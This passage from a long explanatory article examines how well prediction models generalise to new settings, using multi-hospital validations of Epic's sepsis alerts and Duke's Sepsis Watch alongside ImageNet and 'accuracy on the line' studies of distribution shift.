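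Published validations are also not a random sample of the places where doctors might use a score. Wessler and colleagues found that scores kept more of their advantage over guessing when the validation appeared in the same article as the score than when unconnected authors did the validation. The difference was 9.8 percentage points, or about 0.03 of AUROC for a typical score. If authors tend to leave out bad results, the published average is too high, and the published spread may be too small. But 42% of the validations that Wessler and colleagues rated used distantly related patients, which could make the spread larger than it would be if doctors used each score only as intended. It is hard to say which bias is bigger.

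Riley and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing QRISK2, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, at 364 British general practices. The records came from one database, and each practice's result counted, good or bad. The average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was about 17 times as wide, from 0.76 to 0.88. That implies a tau of about 0.03, or just over half the registry's average. Practices in one country are probably more alike than hospitals around the world, so the spread is likely to be larger for a score that doctors use in many countries.

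## Sepsis alerts: one product in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. The best-known model is the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the same version, so researchers could test one unchanged model at several hospitals over the same period instead of comparing papers that used different methods.

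Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than 325 million patients, released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

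The first large outside test gave a much lower figure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

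Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for doctors and nurses, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more septic patients. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

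### Version 1 in nine hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 at nine networked US hospitals, on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the separate figures for each hospital:

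| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
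| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

All nine results are below the range that Epic reported, and they differ greatly from each other. Someone who tested only at hospital A would have concluded that the model was barely better than guessing, while someone who tested only at hospital C would have found it mediocre but possibly useful. Both would have had a very large sample and a very narrow confidence interval. Each hospital's interval contains the AUROCs of at most two of the others.

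The nine results together allow a forecast for a tenth hospital. Their mean is 0.653 and their standard deviation is 0.069. Sampling noise at each hospital is only about 0.005, so nearly all of that standard deviation is real between-dataset spread. It is somewhat larger than the average of 0.055 for heart-disease scores. The prediction interval has the same form as for those scores, except that with only nine hospitals the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.306 (from the t-distribution):

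0.653 ± 2.306 × 0.069 × √(1 + 1/9) = 0.653 ± 0.168, or 0.49 to 0.82

So the model could be useless or fairly good at the tenth hospital. Its AUROC there has about a 9% chance of reaching 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. This calculation assumes that the tenth hospital is a random draw from the same population as the other nine and that AUROCs follow a bell curve, and nine values are too few to confirm the bell curve. Hospitals in one network may also be more alike than hospitals in general, in which case the interval is too narrow.

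Lyons and colleagues found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports one explanation they suggest, which is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8, but it shrinks to about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Hospital H had a below-average sepsis rate, yet the model's AUROC there was only 0.60, so a buyer could not have predicted that result from the sepsis rate alone.

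The performance of Epic's other models also varies between hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and four others, and for each of the five they attributed at least 93% of the variation between sites to real differences instead of sampling noise. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an emergency transfer to intensive care, had an average AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own three sites. But its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single study, so Epic's figure would have misled some of those hospitals.

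### Version 2 and borrowed thresholds

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different method, which combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 in four health systems, on 227,091 encounters. For each system they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

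| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

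All four AUROCs in the first row are fairly high, but the thresholds in the second row show that moving the model between hospitals could still cause trouble. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have caught fewer septic patients, perhaps far fewer, because it would have missed those whose highest scores were at least 14 but below 37. For example, if ten septic patients have highest scores of 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 19, 24, 31, 42 and 60, a threshold of 14 catches six of them and a threshold of 37 catches two. With Michigan's threshold, Emory would have caught more than 60% of its cases, but with more false alarms.

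Even with the right threshold for each site, Michigan's staff would have had to deal with about 160 false alarms per 1,000 patients, compared with about 40 for MetroHealth's.

Each of the four systems had tuned version 2 on its own patients, so these thresholds belong to different classifiers. A score of 30 at Emory and a score of 30 at Michigan come from models with different parameters, which may explain part of the difference in thresholds. The study therefore tests Epic's design combined with local training. It can't show how any of the tuned models would perform at the other three sites, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned model.

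However, they also ran version 1, which nobody had tuned, on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, a gap of 0.19 compared with 0.10 for version 2. Version 2 was better at every site. Tuning or the new design may have made its results more even, but four sites are too few to be sure that the smaller gap isn't due to chance.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86, and the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation caught 62% of sepsis cases. In the four health systems, the same threshold would have caught less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

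Tuttle and colleagues also found that the AUROC depends heavily on what testers count as one prediction. They got the figure of 0.86 by using each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 for the same model at the same hospitals. A developer who compares the first kind of figure from one hospital with the second kind from another could easily mistake a difference in method for a failure to generalise.

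### A model that held steady

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, is the best counterexample. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROCs were 0.919, 0.906, 0.960 and 0.928.

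The threshold carried over as well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a threshold of 0.8 (the scores run from 0 to 1) caught between 71% and 78% of sepsis cases at all four departments, and between 14% and 21% of alerts were correct. The 14% figure came from a standalone department where only 1% of patients had sepsis. A low rate of disease reduces the share of correct alerts even if a model recognises the disease equally well.

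Testing Sepsis Watch at any one of the four departments would have given a developer roughly the right expectation for the other three. The same calculation as before gives a prediction interval for a fifth department of about 0.85 to 1, the maximum. The interval is wide for such similar results because there are only four of them. It also applies only to departments like these, which all belong to one system in one part of Ohio and probably share many procedures. Valan and colleagues say that nobody knows how well the model generalises beyond North Carolina and Ohio. Most of them work at Duke, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

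Sepsis may also be easiest to predict in emergency departments. In a study of version 2 of Epic's model, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch's results might have varied more if the test had included patients who had already spent weeks in hospital.

### How much of the spread is covariate shift

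That comparison of wards comes from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which is also the best evidence on another possible cause of the spread. No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers infer it from records, and they use different rules to do so. Dutta and colleagues took one tuned copy of version 2 and one set of 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and applied three common definitions:

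| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |

The patients and their scores were identical in all three rows. Only the labels differed, which is pure concept shift, and this changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

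Different definitions of sepsis therefore probably explain part of the gap between Epic's figures for version 1 and the Michigan result. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Dutta and colleagues mention another outside study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, as high as Epic's best figure.

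Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 in all four health systems, so different written definitions cannot explain the range from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But doctors' habits affect the labels even when the definition is the same. As the researchers applied it, Sepsis-3 requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital order these more readily, a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to count as septic there than at another hospital, so p(y|x) differs.

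Treatment habits can affect the inputs too. Version 1 used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite a second Michigan study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded scores from after treatment began. The model had apparently relied on the doctors' own suspicions, and how well that shortcut works depends on how promptly a hospital's doctors act. Version 2 seems to rely on it less. In the four health systems, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the evaluation stopped at the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, stopping at the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but stopping at the first lactate test, another common check for sepsis, reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

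As with the heart-disease scores, patients who are alike are harder to rank, and a high sepsis rate often goes with a sicker and more uniform group. Hospitals have different proportions of emergency, ward and intensive-care patients. This is covariate shift, and it would make the AUROC of a fixed model vary between hospitals even if p(y|x) were the same everywhere. The four health systems fit this pattern. At Emory and MetroHealth, where version 2 did best, the median visit lasted about five hours and most sepsis began in the emergency department. At Michigan and Oregon, the median visit lasted about a day or more, and most sepsis began later.

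Wards may differ in how patient variables relate to sepsis, as well as in their mix of patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that in one hospital, 95% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. This is weak evidence of concept shift, because significance also depends on the number of patients and on how much they vary.

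Nobody has yet worked out how much of the spread each of these causes explains. That would require individual records from many hospitals, an unchanged model and a diagnosis that does not depend on what the doctors ordered. Covariate shift very likely contributes, but the nine hospitals' results don't measure how much. The size of the spread matters more than its cause to a hospital deciding whether to switch the alerts on.

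### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

If other hospitals' results are such a poor guide, a hospital could test the model on its own patients. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, want this to become the standard. The hospital would first test the model on its past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, storing the scores without showing them to staff, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. It would use the new data to tune the model and repeat the test regularly for as long as the model is in use.

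They mainly argue that researchers usually choose external datasets for their availability rather than for how well they represent the places that will use the model. They also doubt that some models should generalise at all. Many medical models use what they call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care more than the patient's biology. They remark that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. In a longer version, *All models are local*, they consider whether a hospital without data could rely on a test from a similar population. They reply that there is no validated way to measure similarity, and that hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and procedures.

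The nine-hospital results support testing the model locally. Hospital A had about 7,800 encounters a month, roughly 900 of them with sepsis. A single month in silent mode would have been enough to estimate the model's AUROC to within about 0.02 and show that it was nearly useless there. The test is also worth repeating because conditions can change abruptly. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* describes one such change in early 2020.

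Small hospitals would find the proposal much harder to follow. To estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 cases of sepsis. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so at that rate each would need more than three years. Tuning requires even more data (Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for version 2), as well as staff and computing power that many hospitals lack. It does not guarantee equal results, as the four health systems found.

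Repeated tests also become harder to interpret once the alerts are live. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the model will seem correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition, and a useful alert will count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first of these biases in their study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 replaced version 1. Silent mode avoids both problems, but a hospital that depends on the alerts may be unwilling to turn them off for a test.

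Local validation also comes too late for some decisions. A developer has to decide whether a model is ready for release, and what to promise, before any customer has tested it. A hospital has to decide whether a trial is worth the cost. Both need a forecast for hospitals that have no results yet, which one hospital's test cannot provide, however often it is repeated. *All models are local* seems to go too far in suggesting that external validation may not be necessary. External tests at several sites, reported separately, made the forecast of 0.49 to 0.82 for version 1 possible. With such figures in 2018, Epic could have warned customers that the model might be no better than chance at their hospital.

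Local tests could supply these figures if hospitals published them, including unfavorable figures, but few have so far. Hundreds of hospitals used version 1, but Patel and colleagues' search of the literature up to August 2025 found only three studies of it that met their criteria. These covered the nine networked hospitals and the University of Michigan.

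## Object recognition: the case that one shifted test set predicts the rest

The best evidence that one shifted test set can be enough comes from object recognition, the task of naming the main object in a photograph. Computer vision researchers have run hundreds of classifiers on the same shifted test sets, whereas hospitals usually have only a few models to compare. The researchers found that a classifier that does better than others on one set usually does better on the other sets too.

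Much of this work uses classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's own test set comes from the same source as its training data, so it serves as a random held-out set. Researchers have built several shifted test sets to go with it:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |
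| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths |

A dog in a cartoon or in fog is still a dog, so these are close to pure covariate shifts.

### Lower accuracy, same order

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-v2 to check whether developers had tuned newer classifiers to the test photographs on which they had compared classifiers for almost a decade. If so, the newer classifiers would lose much of their lead over older ones on new photographs.

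Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, but the order barely changed:

| Classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet-v2 | Rank, ImageNet | Rank, ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well. Accuracy on ImageNet-v2 is about 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 percentage points. A classifier that was 10 points better than another on ImageNet was therefore about 11 points better on ImageNet-v2, so the gap grew slightly instead of shrinking as suspected.

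Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they don't claim that it is the true explanation. Each photograph has a difficulty t, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t). Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

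accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit, the inverse of Φ, turns this accuracy into (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. If each classifier is plotted as a point using the probits of its accuracies on two test sets, the points must therefore lie on a straight line. Suppose σ is 1 and three classifiers have skills of 1, 1.5 and 2. On a test set with a mean difficulty of 0, their accuracies are 76%, 86% and 92%. On one with a mean difficulty of 0.5, all three do worse but stay in the same order, with accuracies of 64%, 76% and 86%.

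In this model, the classifiers keep the same order under any mix of inputs q(x) because there is only one kind of difficulty. A more skilled classifier has a lower error probability r(x) on every photograph x, so its overall error is lower whatever the mix. If one classifier is better at blurred photographs and another at photographs taken through wire mesh, which one has the lower overall error depends on the mix.

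### Thousands of classifiers on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 tests. For each pair of datasets, they fitted a line to the probits of the accuracies. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

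| Training data | Shifted test set | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
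| Wildlife cameras, after first training on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

In experiments on several of these pairs, changing a classifier's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line.

If accuracy on each shifted test set follows accuracy on the random held-out set this closely, the shifted accuracies must also follow each other. For shifts like most of those in the table, a developer with 50 classifiers could probably test them all on one shifted set and expect the most accurate one to be at or near the top on the others. But with an R² of 0.996, the developer could have ranked them nearly as well on the original test set, so the shifted set adds little to the ranking.

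The correlation also comes partly from comparing very good classifiers with very bad ones. The ImageNet classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and almost any test would rank the best above the worst. Classifiers with similar accuracy are harder to rank. Among the cell classifiers, for example, the broad order held across test sets, but some neighbours swapped places.

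Miller and colleagues also proved that lines must appear under certain conditions. In their artificial setting, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift rescales the clouds and pushes them in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, including the one along which a linear classifier separates the classes. The push therefore has little effect on any of the classifiers, and their departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

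The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. This assumption fails when a classifier has learned a shortcut. If it recognises cows by the grass around them, for example, a shift to photos of cows on a beach changes the feature it relies on.

Under some shifts, classifiers' accuracy on the original distribution does not linearly predict their accuracy on the shifted one. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs. On Camelyon17-WILDS, classifiers with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at an unseen one.

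### Robustness apart from ordinary accuracy

If accuracy on shifted data mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, a high score on a shifted test set may only mean that the classifier is good, not that it is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. Suppose one classifier drops from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it loses far more. They define:

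effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy that the line predicts

The line is fitted to ordinary classifiers, trained without any special attempt at robustness. By the formula for ImageNet-v2, a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should have 68.6% on the new photographs. If it has 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The conditions included ImageNet-v2, ObjectNet, video frames, 38 types of corruption, and adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier. Developers had designed 86 of the classifiers to be robust, for example by training them on distorted images.

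The raw accuracies of ordinary classifiers again fell on lines, with an R² of 1.00 for ImageNet-v2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. But among the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. An unusually small loss of accuracy on corrupted photographs was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a classifier would also lose unusually little on new ones.

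Part of the reason may be that the classifiers had so little effective robustness to predict. Even those that stood out on ImageNet-v2 were only about one or two points above the line. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't help consistently. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness on ImageNet-v2.

Classifiers trained on extra data did much better on ImageNet-R, where effective robustness reached 29 points. But it is hard to say whether ImageNet-R was still a shift for them. Some were trained on a billion Instagram images, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) points out that Instagram has many artistic renditions, which ImageNet deliberately excluded. The same doubt applies to newer models trained on much of the internet, so a test set that is shifted for one model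 may not be shifted for another.

### Methods that help on some shifts only

Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-R, tested four ways of making classifiers more robust. One was to use larger networks. Another was self-attention, which helps a network to relate distant parts of an image. The others were data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and pretraining on a larger collection first. They summarise where each method clearly helped:

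| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R | Clothing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Diverse data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The clothing photographs differed from the training images in the size of the clothes, how much of them was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

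Every method that helped with the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped with 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with, which is good evidence that one shifted test set can predict another. The prediction worked less well for ImageNet-R, where the style of the image changes. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images and combining two augmentation methods both helped on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-R the pretraining reduced the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while the augmentations reduced it to 53.2%.

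These results seem to conflict with those of Taori and colleagues, who found that robustness to artificial changes does little to predict robustness to natural ones. The studies differ mainly in the natural shifts they tested. ImageNet-v2 consists of ordinary photographs, and training on distorted images helps little with those. ImageNet-R includes drawings and embroidery, which have unusual textures, and many of the distortions also change texture. Taori and colleagues themselves found that the same combination of augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues blame such disputes largely on researchers' desire to establish "the primacy of a single benchmark over others". They recommend testing ImageNet classifiers on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

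### Ranking many classifiers and certifying one

A developer who has to choose between classifiers needs a ranking. A developer who has to decide whether one classifier is good enough needs to know its error rate, and a correlation between test sets does not supply this. Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with photographs of shopfronts illustrates the difference. They trained five networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Each shifted test set changed only the camera, the year or the country. The table gives error rates:

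| Test set | AugMix | Standard training | Speckle noise | Style transfer | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out set | 26.6% | 27.2% | 28.5% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Older camera | 28.0% | 28.6% | 29.5% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| 2017 | 26.5% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2018 | 27.7% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
| France | 55.4% | 56.7% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 59.1% |

AugMix ranks first in every row, and only the last two networks ever tie or change places. Anyone who chose a network using the older camera's images would have chosen the best one for France. But they would also have seen the error rise by at most 1.4 points and might have called the network robust, although its error doubled in France. Testing on the 2017 and 2018 images as well would have made them more confident in that mistaken conclusion. The researchers suggest that French shopfronts and architecture look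 different, but they found no consistent visible differences between cameras or years.

The correlation would still have saved some testing. Each network's error rose by 28.6 to 29.5 points in France, so a developer who had tested four of them there could have forecast the fifth one's error quite accurately. But this forecast depends on results from France.

ImageNet-v2 shows the same difference between order and level. Recht and colleagues made three versions of it from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how strictly they selected photographs by the share of paid annotators who agreed with the label:

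| Version | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The results fit a straight line on all three versions, so any of them could have been used to rank the classifiers. But a developer who could accept a loss of five points would have rejected the average classifier on the matched version and accepted it on the other two. The 14-point range between versions is about as large as the range across almost all neural networks developed since AlexNet.

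The 11-to-14-point drop occurred on the matched version and was largely an artifact of noise in the measured agreement. Engstrom and colleagues compare the flaw to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two sets have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time in the next ten flips.

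They tested this explanation by repeating the matching with fewer annotators, which adds noise. With five annotators per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as they had predicted. They tried two corrections, one of which left 3.6 points unexplained and the other 4.6.

Reducing the noise raised every classifier's accuracy. The noise probably had little effect on the classifiers' order, because the three versions of the new test set differ even more in clarity, and accuracy on each still followed a line when plotted against accuracy on the original test set. Recht and colleagues' finding about rankings therefore still holds, but the noise accounts for most of the apparent failure to generalise.

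*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when classifiers' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of classifiers agree lie on a similar line. Counting agreements requires no labels, so if the line holds in France, a developer with several classifiers and some unlabelled French photographs could estimate each classifier's accuracy there. The method still needs images from the new place, and it may fail when a shortcut is strongly linked to the classes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting performance on shifted data and found that they failed on such datasets.

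### When better classifiers do worse

Shortcuts can also reverse the ranking. If a background goes with one class in the training data and another in the shifted data, relying on it raises accuracy on the training data and lowers it on the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for such reversals in Camelyon17-WILDS by retraining the last layer of each of ten networks for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the training hospitals did worse at the unseen one. The same reversal appeared in four of five other datasets.

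Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these reversals because they mainly compared different network designs, which often learn similar things. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only one training length, the reversal disappeared from their own data too.

Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

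In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the lines in so many benchmarks do not mean that harmful shortcuts are rare. They argue that most benchmarks leave the shortcuts largely intact and so do not penalise a classifier that relies on them. They derive conditions under which a shifted test set can reliably detect reliance on shortcuts, and show that a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets should not appear under those conditions. A test set that produces such a correlation is therefore a poor test for shortcuts.

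Sea turtles are a plausible example. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photos show the animal on a beach and 15% show it underwater. ImageNet-v2's photos were collected from the same photo-sharing website by the same procedure, so its turtles are probably mostly on beaches too. A classifier that relied on sand to recognize them would do well on both datasets.

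A weakness of this argument is that if researchers dismiss every test set that produces a linear trend in accuracy, no result could count as evidence that shortcuts are rarely harmful. Perhaps the benchmarks leave shortcuts intact because most real shifts do too.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, partly answer this by finding reversals inside the usual benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers. They then searched the shifted test set for a subset on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column divides the size of the whole test set by the size of the subset:

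| Shifted test set | Size | Largest reversed subset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1.3 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 2.1 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17, fifth hospital) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 2.4 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 3.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 4.1 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 16 |

The ratio is M from the earlier bounds, the largest factor by which any input's frequency must increase to reverse the ranking. For the X-rays, a new dataset could reverse the ranking without making any type of image more than 1.3 times as common. For the sketches, some images would have to become 16 times as common, so that ranking is much harder to reverse.

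The correlation can be negative on 77% of the X-rays and strongly positive (0.86) on all of them because changes in accuracy on the remaining 23% can outweigh changes on the rest. Suppose that replacing a classifier lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% on the larger group and raises it from 50% to 70% on the smaller one. Overall accuracy rises from 73.1% to 76.2%, although the new classifier is worse for most patients.

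A search through thousands of images could find such subsets by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of classifiers and measured the correlation on others, where it was still negative. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had weak ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The results show that a modest change in the mix of images can reverse the correlation, at least for X-rays. They do not show how often a real hospital's images have such a mix, because the researchers selected the images to make the correlation negative.

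### The same accuracy with different mistakes

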